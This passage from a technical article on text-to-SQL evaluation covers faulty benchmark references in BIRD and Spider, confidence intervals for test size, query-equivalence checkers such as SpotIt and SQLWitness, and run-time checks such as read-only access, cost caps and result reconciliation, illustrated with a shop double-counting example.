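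Twelve of the 16 systems scored higher after correction. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. Systems moved five places on average. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 16 systems, a value that low could easily arise by chance.

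Part of CHESS's rise came from five examples in which the annotators had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that makes a count ignore repeats. CHESS had lost marks on these for counting correctly. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had left the keyword out in two of the same examples and received credit for the mistake. All 16 systems are now old, and 100 questions are too few to rank them precisely. But if a company's reference queries contain a common mistake, its test could also favour a system that makes the same mistake.

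Other audits of BIRD's development set have produced different error rates. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, October 2026) reported that 68 of 200 randomly chosen reference annotations (34%) were wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 examples, about 27% of the set. An older audit that Zhou and colleagues cite found only 106 errors, about 7%, and another found 50.1%. The rates differ partly because the teams count different things as errors, and probably also because some teams searched more thoroughly than others. The lowest figure is hard to reconcile with the two random samples, which suggest that at least a quarter of the examples have some fault.

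A second round of human review does not necessarily remove the errors. In November 2025, BIRD's makers released a new version after a review led by five doctoral students and industry engineers. It still contained 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample. The Illinois audit later found more errors in Spider 2.0 than its makers' own checks might have suggested. They had corrected 45% of their examples in a first round and 5% in a second.

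### Finding the faulty references

Rechecking every reference query by hand takes a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones to recheck first. SAR-Agent flagged 274 of the BIRD Mini-Dev examples, and the researchers confirmed 228 of them, a precision of 83%. It missed 35 of the 263 faulty examples they eventually found, and probably others, because nobody reviewed every example that it passed. It cost $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider 2.0-Snow, so checking 300 reference queries would cost about $130 to $330 at those rates. People would also need time to read its reports.

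Zhou and colleagues use disagreement between models instead. Their program, SALUS, asks several language models from different suppliers to write a query for each question. If the models' results agree with each other but not with the reference, the reference is suspect. Suppose that each of four models is right 65% of the time and that their errors are independent. The chance that all four are wrong is then

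$$(1 - 0.65)^4 \approx 1.5\%.$$

SALUS also compares the structure of the queries, checks the question for cues such as "how many", and estimates how reliable each model is for each kind of query. On 298 human-checked examples, it scored 0.92 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A simple majority vote of four models scored 0.89, so a company could get most of the benefit without the added complexity.

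The independence assumption is weak on private data. If a company's definition of revenue excludes certain refunds and nobody has given the models that definition, all four may include the refunds and produce the same wrong figure. A correct reference query would then look suspicious. Disagreement with the models is a good reason to recheck a reference query, but not to replace it automatically.

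The Google study of verifiers by Alrashed and colleagues shows how much a second signal can narrow the search. One of their verifiers has a language model invent a small database and work out the right answer to the question on that data. It then runs the query and rejects it if the result differs. The verifier rejected 1,067 reference queries from the public benchmarks BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA. The researchers split these into six groups by benchmark and by whether the verifier had also rejected a model's query for the same question. They then examined 15 random queries from each group by hand.

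| What the verifier did | Reference queries in the group | Checked by hand | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the reference, accepted the model's query | 358 | 45 | 43 |
| Rejected both | 709 | 45 | 20 |
| Total | 1,067 | 90 | 63 |

When the verifier rejected the reference but accepted the model's query, the reference was almost always faulty. One of these questions is about the area burned by fires in North Carolina in 2006, but its reference query filters for New York. The 63 faults also include ambiguous questions and a few references that return unrequested columns. When the verifier rejected both queries, fewer than half of the sampled references were faulty. A company with little time should start with cases like those in the first row.

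The total of 63 out of 90, or 70%, covers only queries that the verifier had already rejected. The researchers did not check the queries it accepted, some of which are probably wrong too, so 70% is not the error rate of the three benchmarks. It also gives small groups too much weight, because the researchers checked as many queries from a group of 23 in KaggleDBQA as from a group of 404 in BIRD. Applying 70% to all 1,067 rejected queries would give 747 faulty references. Alrashed and colleagues weighted each group by its size and estimated 674, with a 99% interval from 359 to 910.

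Likewise, if reviewers of a company's own reference set look only at suspicious examples, they can fix many faults but cannot estimate how many remain. To estimate that, they also need to check a random sample of the rest.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose that a system answers 45 of 50 randomly chosen questions correctly. Its measured accuracy is 90%, but another 50 questions would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range that, in repeated sampling, would contain the true accuracy about 95% of the time. One common method, the Wilson interval, is

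$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 45 out of 50, it runs from about 79% to 96%. The true error rate could therefore be one in five or one in 25. More questions narrow the range, but slowly.

| Correct answers | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
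|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |
| 360 of 400 | 87% to 93% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many questions. The first row matters when a company wants a separate figure for each department, because 50 questions spread over five departments leave only 10 for each. If the company draws the same number from every department, it also has to weight the results by how many questions each department actually asks, as in the Google audit.

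Showing that errors are very rare takes even more questions. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-e)^n$. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $e$ is 0.01:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

The company therefore needs 299 checks without an error. If it planned to allow one error, it would need 473. As a rule of thumb, after $n$ checks without an error, the error rate is probably below $3/n$, so 50 perfect answers show only that it is below about 6%.

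These calculations assume that the reference queries are right. A faulty reference can make a correct answer look wrong, or hide a real error if the system makes the same mistake. If 5% of the references are faulty, the measured accuracy can be up to five percentage points too high or too low, and adding more questions of the same quality does not reduce this error. With 1,000 questions and 10% faulty references, the faults can distort the measured accuracy far more than chance does. A company would often learn more from 200 questions that two people had checked carefully.

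Comparing two systems also takes more questions than it might seem. If both answer the same 200 questions, and only system A is right on 12, only system B is right on 6, and they do equally well on the rest, system A is three percentage points ahead. But if the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 24% of the time. Zhou and colleagues estimate that even on the full BIRD development set of 1,534 questions, faulty reference answers make gaps of up to 5.09 points unreliable. At Uber, rerunning the test on an unchanged system could move most measures by about 5%, so the team gave little weight to changes of that size and looked for errors that recurred over longer periods.

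## Judging whether a generated query matches a trusted one

A company with reference queries still needs a rule for deciding whether a generated query matches one. Requiring the same text rejects many correct queries, while requiring the same result on today's data accepts some wrong ones. The table lists the four main options from strictest to loosest, assuming that the reference query is right.

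| The generated query must have | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as the reference | Correct queries written another way | Nothing |
| The same result on every possible database | Queries that differ only on data the company could never have | Nothing |
| The same result on several test databases | The same kind of query, if the test data is unrealistic | Queries that differ only on data missing from the tests |
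| The same result on one database (execution accuracy) | Very little | Queries that happen to agree on that data |

### From identical text to identical results

SQL offers many ways to write the same request. To find the latest order date, a query can take `MAX(order_date)`, or sort the dates from latest to earliest and keep the first row. *OptiSQL* (2026) standardises capital letters, spacing and the order of conditions before comparing texts, but this would not make those two queries match. Spider's official measure formerly compared queries clause by clause. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) tested an adjusted version of that measure on 21 systems. The adjusted measure rejected correct queries on 2.6% of questions on average, and on 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

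Execution accuracy avoids this problem by comparing results, but it depends on the data. Take the double count in the shop. If $a_i$ is the amount of order $i$ and $n_i$ is its number of shipments, the wrong total exceeds the right one by

$$\sum_{i:\, n_i \ge 1} a_i (n_i - 1).$$

The faulty query and the correct one return the same result when every shipped order has exactly one shipment, so a test on such data cannot reveal the mistake. One extra shipment is enough to make their results differ.

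Zhong and colleagues found queries that passed on Spider's own databases but failed on a larger set of test databases for 6.5% of questions on average, and for 11.0% of the hardest ones. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) made 832 small changes to Spider's reference queries, each of which altered the result on at least one test database. Spider's own databases did not reveal 7.0% of these changes.

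Requiring the same result on every possible database is not always a workable remedy, because no program can decide this for every pair of queries. A SQL query can test whether a database meets a complicated logical condition and return a row only if it does. Deciding whether that query is equivalent to one that never returns anything requires deciding whether any finite database meets the condition. The mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can do this for all such conditions. A program that tries every database in order of size will eventually find one that separates two queries if they differ, but it will run forever if they are equivalent.

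Every tool is therefore limited in some way. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some tools are always right when they declare two queries equivalent, but fail to recognise some equivalent pairs. Others look for a counterexample, a database on which the two queries return different results. Counterexamples are more useful for scoring generated queries, because a person can see from one what went wrong.

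### Finding a database that separates two queries

Zhong and colleagues build a small set of test databases for each reference query, which they call a distilled test suite:

1. A program changes the reference query in one place at a time. It might replace `>=` with `>`, change a number by one or delete a condition. Spider's reference queries had 94 such variants each on average.
2. The program fills the schema with random data that respects column types and foreign keys. It mixes in values from the reference query and values close to them, so a query about people aged 34 gets some rows with 34 and some with 35.
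3. It runs the reference query and the variants on each random database. It keeps the database only if this exposes a variant that no database kept so far has exposed.
4. A generated query passes if it matches the reference query on every database the program kept.

The program kept an average of 42 databases per query from the 1,000 random ones for each schema. The random databases missed less than 1% of the variants, while Spider's own databases missed 5%. Building the suites took about a week on 16 processors. Running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, versus 1.2 minutes on Spider's own databases.

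In the shop, the suite must include an order that has not shipped, to distinguish the trusted query from the variant without the shipment filter. No single change produces the faulty join, so the suite doesn't have to include a split shipment, but random data will usually contain one. If ten shipments are each assigned at random to one of ten orders, the chance that they all go to different orders is $10!/10^{10}$, or about 0.04%. Random data can miss rarer cases. One of Spider's reference queries counts dogs younger than the average age. The suite could not distinguish it from a variant that also counts dogs of exactly the average age, because no random database contained such a dog.

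*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces random data with a systematic search for a database on which the two queries give different results. It limits each table to a few rows and treats every value as an unknown. SpotIt translates both queries into formulas over these unknowns and adds the condition that the results differ. It then runs an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or shows that none exist. Any solution is a counterexample, and SpotIt runs both queries on it in a real database to confirm the difference. If there is no solution, SpotIt raises the limit by one row per table and tries again, up to five rows in the main experiments.

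The two shop queries always agree when each table has one row, because a single shipment cannot split an order. With two rows per table, the solver can link both shipments to the same order, which makes the totals differ.

A search that finds no difference proves only that the queries agree on every database up to the size limit, provided that the formulas describe SQL correctly. For example, a query for customers with at least 10 orders and one for customers with more than 10 both return nothing when the orders table has five rows, so a search limited to five rows can't tell them apart. SpotIt found few extra mismatches when it allowed more than three rows, which suggests that most differences show up on tiny databases. But it tried no more than seven rows, so it would also have missed this difference.

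Klopfenstein and colleagues used SpotIt to recheck ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, and the leading system dropped from 71.3% to 58.8%, which put it in third place. Finding a counterexample took less than four seconds on average for every system. SpotIt could translate 94% to 97% of the query pairs that had passed BIRD's official test. On the harder Spider 2.0, it could translate only 61% of the passing pairs for one system and 51% for GPT-5. About half of the queries it could not handle used window functions, which compute values such as rankings and running totals. Analysts use these often, so a company may see coverage closer to the Spider 2.0 figures. SpotIt leaves a query marked as correct if it cannot translate the pair or runs out of time, so even the lower scores may count some mismatched queries as correct.

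Some counterexamples contain data that no real database would hold. One BIRD question asks for a football team's average build-up speed. The generated query uses `AVG`, which skips missing speeds, while the reference query divides the total by the number of all rows. The two differ only if a speed is missing, and none is missing in the actual data. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, extend the tool to avoid such cases. SpotIt+ examines an example database and extracts five kinds of rules:

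- the range of a number
- the fixed list of values a column can take
- columns that are never empty
- columns whose value determines another column's value
- pairs of number columns in which one is never larger than the other

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then judges which rules would also hold for other data and widens ranges that are too narrow. On BIRD, it kept 1,916 of 6,264 rules.

This filtering matters because rules inferred from a sample can be too strict. In one BIRD database, average incomes run from 8,110 to 12,541. One question is about districts where the average exceeds 8,000, but the reference query also includes districts at exactly 8,000. A rule that no average income is below 8,110 would hide this mistake. The shop's owner faces the same choice about a rule against split shipments. If the warehouse software forbids them, the two shop queries are equivalent on the shop's database. If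 the shop just hasn't split an order yet, the rule would hide the double count.

With the filtered rules, the ten systems scored 6.1 to 8.8 points below their official results, compared with 8.7 to 12.5 points without extracted rules. The average time to find a counterexample fell from 1.7 to 0.9 seconds, because the rules leave fewer databases to search.

Both versions of SpotIt need a formula for every SQL feature, and features differ between database systems. An and Rigger (2026), in *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation*, avoid formulas by running the queries on the real database software. Their tool, SQLWitness, fills small tables with a few basic values such as 0, 1 and a missing value, plus the values in the queries and numbers next to them. It stops when new data no longer triggers new behaviour in the queries. They compared it with four other tools, including SpotIt,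 on 26,665 query pairs for four database systems. SQLWitness could run every pair and found the most mismatches on all six benchmarks. It took 0.12 seconds on average, compared with 2.28 seconds for SpotIt. The three tools that rely on formulas, including SpotIt, failed to process at least 95% of the pairs written for Microsoft's SQL Server.

SQLWitness still misses some differences. On Spider and BIRD, three tools together separated 1,111 query pairs. SQLWitness separated 923 of these in all ten runs and 50 in none. For example, its basic values include no negative numbers, so it could not distinguish sorting by longitude from sorting by its absolute value. An and Rigger suggest running SQLWitness first and using a slower solver on the pairs it fails to separate.

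Solvers are also improving. Ding and colleagues' SQLution handled all 997 pairs in a test based on Spider, while an earlier tool, Polygon, handled 716. But a solver can wrongly report no difference if its formulas are wrong. An and Rigger found that VeriEQL, the engine inside SpotIt, treated the filters `name = 'a'` and `name = 'a' OR name2 = 'b'` as equivalent, although they can select different rows.

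### When a mismatch is not an error

A counterexample proves that two queries differ, but doesn't show which one is wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 mismatches by hand. The reference query was wrong in more than half of them, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%.

Liu and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by having two SQL experts judge the answers of two specialised text-to-SQL models to 508 reworded Spider questions. The experts did not see the reference queries or the test results. For the two models, they judged 37% and 36% of the answers that the distilled suite had rejected to be wrong, along with 18% and 15% of those it had accepted. The experts therefore found most of the rejected answers acceptable. When the experts agreed with each other, the suite and the single database each matched their verdict only 74% to 80% of the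 time.

The same researchers had an AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, examine 521 answers that passed on the single database but failed on the suite. It attributed 26% to real errors, 37% to vague questions, 21% to suspected faults in the reference queries and 16% to unrealistic test data. People checked only the suspected reference faults and confirmed them in about half of the flagged questions, so the exact shares are uncertain. A company that adopts stricter testing will probably need to review many of the new mismatches before counting them as failures. Small counterexamples make this quicker because the reviewer has only a few rows to read.

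### Rules for comparing results

Any method that compares results also needs rules for when two results count as the same. The data owner can set these rules when agreeing on what each question means.

Row order matters only if the question asks for a ranking or a sorted list. An and Rigger compare the order if either query sorts its rows, while Liu and colleagues do so only if the reference query does. Liu and colleagues' rule suits text-to-SQL better, because sorting a list without being asked is not a mistake. Ties can also make two correct queries disagree. If two products share first place and the query keeps one row, the database can return either. Such unclear sorting caused 54% of VeriEQL's false counterexamples. The reference query should either specify how to break a tie or return all the tied products.

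BIRD's official test ignores duplicate rows. If a query lists shipped orders by joining the two shop tables, it returns orders 1, 1 and 2. The test would accept this as a match for 1 and 2, but a user who counts the rows would report three orders. Comparing how often each row appears is safer, unless the question only asks which values occur.

SQL distinguishes a missing value from zero and from an empty result, but a manager may not. For a month without shipments, `SUM` returns a missing value unless the query replaces it with 0. SpotIt ignores counterexamples in which one query returns no rows and the other returns a missing value. Treating such results as the same is reasonable if users would read them the same way. But a missing value inside a calculation can change the answer, so the owner of the metric has to decide how to handle it. For example, if three orders have amounts of 100,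 50 and a missing value, the average is 75 if the query skips the missing amount and 50 if it counts it as 0.

Extra columns are often harmless, such as the customer's age when someone asks who the oldest customer is. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) scores each result at three levels of strictness. The loosest ignores column names and order and allows extra columns, as long as the number of rows matches. Comparing the levels shows how many failures come only from layout. But ignoring column names would also let through a result that swaps revenue and cost, so the rule should check that each required figure has the right label. Extra columns also cost money on very large tables, as *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) points out.

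*SQLMorph* (2026) gives partial credit based on the share of returned cells that are right and the share of expected cells that the query found. Lageweg and colleagues do something similar with the numbers in a result. Such scores help developers see whether a query returns too much or too little. They should not replace the decision to accept or reject the query, because a list of customers owed a refund may be 95% right and still leave some of them unpaid.

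Averages need a small tolerance because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately. Counts and money should match exactly. In *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate money in its smallest unit, such as cents, and specify when to round. Suppose three one-cent payments are converted at a rate of 0.5 and halves round up. Rounding each payment gives a total of 3 cents, while adding them first gives 1.5 cents, which rounds to 2. A loose tolerance would hide the error if a query rounded at the wrong point.

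### Testing without copying production data

Comparing results requires a database to run both queries on. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that companies often cannot provide one, for example when several clients share a system or data is spread over many systems. Distilled suites, SpotIt and SQLWitness generate their own data, so they need only the schema and the two queries. SpotIt+ also needs example data, and its rule check sends sample values to OpenAI. A company that cannot allow this could run a model on its own computers or have staff write the rules.

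*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses a language model to create more natural test data from the question and the schema. The model picks the relevant tables and columns and fills them with rows. A second step scores the data on criteria such as valid keys, variety and fit with the question, and triggers a new version if the average is below 8 out of 10. A generated query must then match the reference query on both the benchmark's database and the new one.

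Under this stricter test, five systems lost 5.5 to 9.1 points on BIRD. On Spider 2.0, GPT-5.4 had scored 40.0% and lost 10.4 or 14.1 points, depending on which model created the data. Data from a single simple prompt, without table selection or scoring, lowered scores by less on BIRD but by nearly as much on Spider 2.0. Some of the lost points may reflect unrealistic data rather than wrong queries. The generated data can also fail to expose wrong queries. On BIRD, the reference query returned at least one row on only 82% of the generated databases. On the rest, a wrong query that also returns nothing will pass, so a company should discard those databases unless the test is meant to produce an empty result.

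Invented data must follow the rules of the business as well as the schema. Zhu and colleagues require every refund to belong to a sale and not to exceed the money received. A single February refund for a January sale can then distinguish a query that subtracts refunds in the month they occur from one that subtracts them in the month of the sale. In their main test, the query did not match the business definition in 144 pairs, but in 63 of these it still gave the right figure on the current data. Running the queries on eight invented ledgers, each with at most five sales, exposed 137 of the 144 mismatches and rejected none of the 36 pairs that the researchers had labelled as matching. The researchers wrote the definitions and the schema themselves, so real company data may be harder to cover.

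For the shop, four orders are enough to expose several likely mistakes:

| order_id | amount | Number of shipments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | missing | 1 |

The correct total for shipped orders is 200. The query with the faulty join returns 300, the attempted fix with `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)` returns 100, and a query that omits the shipment condition returns 250. Order 4 has no amount, so an average that skips it also differs from one that counts it.

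The test should run on the same database software as the real system. On SQLite and PostgreSQL, dividing a sum of ages by a count drops the fraction and can give 20 where `AVG` gives 20.5, while on MySQL both give 20.5. An and Rigger checked 867 published translations of BIRD queries from SQLite to MySQL or PostgreSQL and found that 8.4% ran but could return a different result from the original.

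A team that finds a database that exposes a mistake can keep that database as a permanent test. When Klopfenstein and colleagues tested each system on the counterexamples found for the other nine, scores fell by up to one more point.

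## Checks that run with the query

The tests in the previous section all need a reference query, which a new question doesn't have. Software can still inspect the generated query before it runs, limit what it can do, and test the result. Some of these checks protect the database by stopping queries that would change data, show it to the wrong person or run up a large bill. Others are meant to catch wrong answers. The faulty shop query, which returns 250 instead of 150, passes all the protective checks because it is valid, harmless and cheap.

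### Parsing and names

A parser checks the query against the grammar of the company's database system and rejects it if, say, a bracket is missing. The next check looks up every table, column and function to make sure it exists. Neither check needs a language model or reads any business data, so both take very little compute. Varadharajan and colleagues run checks like these before execution, so many faulty queries never use database time. Their system also uses rules to fix small mistakes, for example by replacing another vendor's date function with the Snowflake version.

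Valid SQL can still give wrong answers. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about Chicago's crime records. Adding explicit rules to its prompt raised the share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%. But in every run, four to six of the 96 questions got a wrong result, and the system's retries could not help because these queries had passed validation.

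A name check can also miss a wrong name. In a case from Shen and colleagues, an inner query used a column, `disp_id`, that its own table did not have. SQLite found a column of that name in the outer query's table and used it, which made the filter true for every row. A checker therefore has to work out which table each column comes from.

Shen and colleagues' tool, MapleDoctor, also looks for signs of silent errors. It flags a division of two whole numbers, which drops the fraction in SQLite, and a join on columns that have no values in common. Of 3,771 wrong queries from older systems, it flagged 1,416 (38%), including those that failed to run. It also flagged 265 correct queries. It did much worse on the answers of GPT-4o, a better model, to the easy questions in Spider, where it flagged 29 of 328 wrong queries and 58 correct ones. Checking and repairing a query took 1.2 seconds on average,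 nearly all of it spent on calls to a language model.

As the first section noted, the schema's keys can reveal the shop's double count. *Grain Theory* (2026) turns this into an automatic check of a table's grain, meaning what one row stands for. The shop's join changes the grain from one row per order to one row per shipment, so the check warns that a sum of order amounts may be too high. Reducing the shipments to one row per order before joining prevents the double count.

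This check works even before the first split shipment, but it needs the table keys, and many warehouses do not declare them. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a checker that blocks queries that clearly break a declared rule but passes those it cannot analyse. A pass from such a checker may therefore mean only that it could not analyse the query.

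### Permissions, costs and time limits

If the system connects through a read-only database account, no query the model writes can change or delete anything. This is safer than searching the SQL for words such as `DELETE`, because the database enforces the limit. The query should also run with the permissions of the person who asked, so that the database can apply row-level security, which limits the rows each person can see.

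In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) tested what happens without such enforcement, using 100 questions modelled on car dealers' reports. A model that was given exact definitions of every metric but not the access rules broke those rules on 35% to 47% of questions. Pillai then gave the model the rules and had a program reject any query without the required filter. This eliminated violations with all four models tested, which came from three suppliers, but accuracy still depended on the model. The full system used about five times as many tokens as plain text-to-SQL and took 1.3 times as long. A company that enforces access in the database gets this particular protection without most of the extra tokens and time.

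Permissions can also make a correct query return a misleading result. If a regional manager asks for the company's total sales, the database may return only that region's total, so the answer should state which rows it covers.

In a dry run, the database plans a query without running it. BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, also estimates how much data the query would scan, so a system can reject an expensive query before it runs. The *Argo-Bench* tests ran on BigQuery with a cap of 20 GiB per query, or about 12 cents at the list price of $6.25 per TiB. The tests did not limit the number of queries, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 used an average of $0.82 of BigQuery per task. A company therefore needs a budget for each question as well as for each query.

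The amount of data scanned does not reveal every slow query. A query that joins two tables of a million rows each without a join condition reads little data but produces a trillion rows. A time limit would stop it, but can also stop correct queries. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) set a five-second limit on the BIRD benchmark, and two of the 1,534 reference queries exceeded it.

A cost check sometimes finds a wrong answer too. Pillai's system flags a query without a date filter if the question is about a particular period. Such a query scans more data than necessary and usually returns the wrong total.

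### Tests on the result

Running a query reveals errors that planning the query cannot, such as a type mismatch that depends on the data. The system can then send the query back to the model, but it should only send back some queries. Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite only the queries that failed, returned nothing or returned missing values. This corrected 75 queries and broke 4, whereas rewriting every query corrected 140 and broke 47.

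Other tests look at the rows that come back. Zhou and Lin flag a query if it fails, returns nothing or returns too many copies of the same rows. They measure copies with

$$\text{duplication ratio} = \frac{\text{rows} - \text{distinct rows}}{\text{rows}}$$

and flag a ratio of 0.80 or more. They tested this on BIRD with DeepEye-SQL, a text-to-SQL system running on the open model Qwen3-Coder. The tests flagged 77 of 1,532 queries, and 84% of those were wrong. Detection takes microseconds because the rows have already arrived. But across three systems, the tests found only 35% to 43% of the queries whose sole fault was the number of repeated rows. Automatically adding `DISTINCT` to DeepEye-SQL's flagged queries corrected 30 and broke 8.

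Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited a production system with two more tests. One checks that at least 85% of the distinct values in one of the joined columns also occur in the other. The other checks that every number in the written answer appears in the query's result. The second test is useful because the Chicago agent repeated the number exactly in only 47% of its answers to single-number questions.

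None of these tests detects the shop's double count, because the `SUM` hides the repeated rows. Detecting it requires testing the join itself or comparing the result with a trusted total.

| Test | What it finds in the shop | Exposes the 250? |
|---|---|---|
| Result has rows and few copies | One row, no copies | No |
| Joined columns share values | Every `order_id` matches | No |
| Written number matches the result | 250 in both | No |
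| `order_id` is unique in orders | It is unique | No |
| `order_id` is unique in shipments | Order 1 appears twice | Yes |
| Row count stays the same after the join | 2 orders become 3 rows | Yes |
| Total agrees with the ledger | Ledger shows 150 | Yes |

The simple row count can fail. In the four-order test data from the previous section, the join repeats the order with two shipments and drops the one that has not shipped. There are four rows both before and after it, even though the total is 300 instead of 200. It is safer to compare the joined rows with the number of different orders among them:

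```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS joined_rows,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS different_orders
FROM orders AS o
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.order_id = o.order_id;
```

This returns 4 and 3 on the four-order data, and 3 and 2 in the original shop. The extra query reads mostly the same tables as the original, so on a large warehouse it can use about as much compute.

The uniqueness test is easier to reuse, because a company can run it once after each data load and store the result. But it finds nothing until the data includes an order sent in more than one shipment. It also raises false alarms. For example, it flags a query for the largest order amount, which is correct even if the join repeats some orders.

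Reconciliation, which compares the query's total with a figure the company already trusts, can catch errors that nobody thought to test for. In an illustrative example from Venkat and Anjali, a query counts the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. It returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago. The column exists and the arithmetic is right, but anyone with a reliable earlier count would notice the difference.

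The trusted figure has to cover the same thing as the question. In the four-order data, a query that omits the shipment condition would match a ledger total of 250 for all orders. A broader total can still serve as an upper limit if no amount is negative. Shipped orders cannot then be worth more than all orders, so the 300 from the faulty join must be wrong.

Automatic checks tend to do better on planted errors than on real ones. Venkat and Anjali took correct answers and inserted one of four errors: a non-existent table, a badly matched join, a stand-in code such as -1 treated as a real value, or a wrong number in the text. The system's checks stopped all 60 examples of each error. On GPT-5.1's actual answers to BIRD questions, the system used a fuller score that added a judging model and repeated samples. It withheld 43.7% of the wrong answers and 35.7% of the correct ones. GPT-5.1 rarely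 invented tables, so the check for non-existent tables could catch few of its errors.

### Probing the data and checking requirements

PV-SQL, Tian and Zhang's system from the first section, adds a check of the query against the user's question. In their worked example, a user asks for the top three unique product categories by percentage of California orders shipped late in 2023.

1. **Probe.** The model runs up to five small exploratory queries. `SELECT DISTINCT state FROM customers LIMIT 5` shows that the database stores states as codes such as "CA". Another probe shows shipping dates beside required dates, and the model concludes that "late" means shipped after the required date.
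2. **Draft.** The model writes a query using what it has learned.
3. **Extract requirements.** A program searches the question for set phrases, without using a language model. "Top 3" requires sorting and `LIMIT 3`, "percentage" requires a division, and "unique" requires `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY`. The year 2023 must also appear.
4. **Check.** The database tests the grammar with `EXPLAIN`, a command that plans a query without running it, and then runs the query. The program looks for each required element and finds that the limit and the year are missing.
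5. **Repair.** The model gets the list of problems and rewrites the query. The system repeats the check and repair up to five times.

The program checks that 2023 appears, but not which date it applies to, so the repaired query could filter on the order date and still pass. The shop's double count would pass too, because "total" requires a `SUM` and both the right and the wrong query have one. A probe that counted shipments per order would reveal the split shipment, but the model isn't required to run it.

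Tian and Zhang measured what each part contributes on BIRD, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Execution accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 52.2% | 1.9 |
| Full PV-SQL | 65.1% | 3.4 |
| PV-SQL without probes | 62.1% | 1.0 |
| PV-SQL without checking and repair | 61.8% | 3.1 |
| PV-SQL with a language model doing the checking | 59.1% | 6.6 |

The best of seven rival methods scored 60.4%. Probing and rule-based checking each added about three points, while checking with GPT-4o gave worse results than no checking. The rules probably did better than GPT-4o because they rarely raise false alarms: 99.4% of BIRD's reference queries met all the requirements the program extracted. Repairs fixed 90.8% of the violations, but 8.7% of the time they broke a requirement the query had previously met.

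More rules would help only to a limited extent. When Tian and Zhang took the requirements from the reference query instead of the question, PV-SQL corrected 15.7% of its remaining failures, which would raise its accuracy to about 70.6%.

Probing may help stronger models more. Cao and colleagues tested a similar method on 120 questions from Spider 2.0-Snow, giving the models the right tables and columns. Probing raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 36.7% to 41.7%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 50.8% to 67.5%. Newer models now outperform both.

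### Is a query that runs probably right?

Knowing that a query ran and returned rows did not help distinguish correct queries from wrong ones in a July 2026 test on 800 BIRD questions (Richardson, 2026, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*). GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each question, and Richardson scored the one it produced most often, which was correct 45.1% of the time. Whether that query ran and returned rows had an AUROC of 0.500. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random correct query above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Agreement among repeated samples and the verdicts of other models predicted correctness better, as the next section explains.

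For a test with only two outcomes,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - q}{2}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct queries that pass and $q$ is the share of wrong queries that pass. A value of 0.500 means that wrong queries passed as often as correct ones. Faulty reference queries in BIRD may have pulled the figure somewhat towards 0.5, but results from other systems suggest that the main finding is sound for good ones.

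The value of this test varies across the three systems for which Zhou and Lin give counts. In their data, every query that failed or returned nothing was wrong, so $p$ is 1. The last column shows the formula's result with that value.

| System | Wrong queries | Of these, failed or returned nothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 baseline | 1,034 | 514 | 0.75 |
| DAIL-SQL with GPT-4 | 791 | 196 | 0.62 |
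| DeepEye-SQL with Qwen3-Coder | 523 | 7 | 0.51 |

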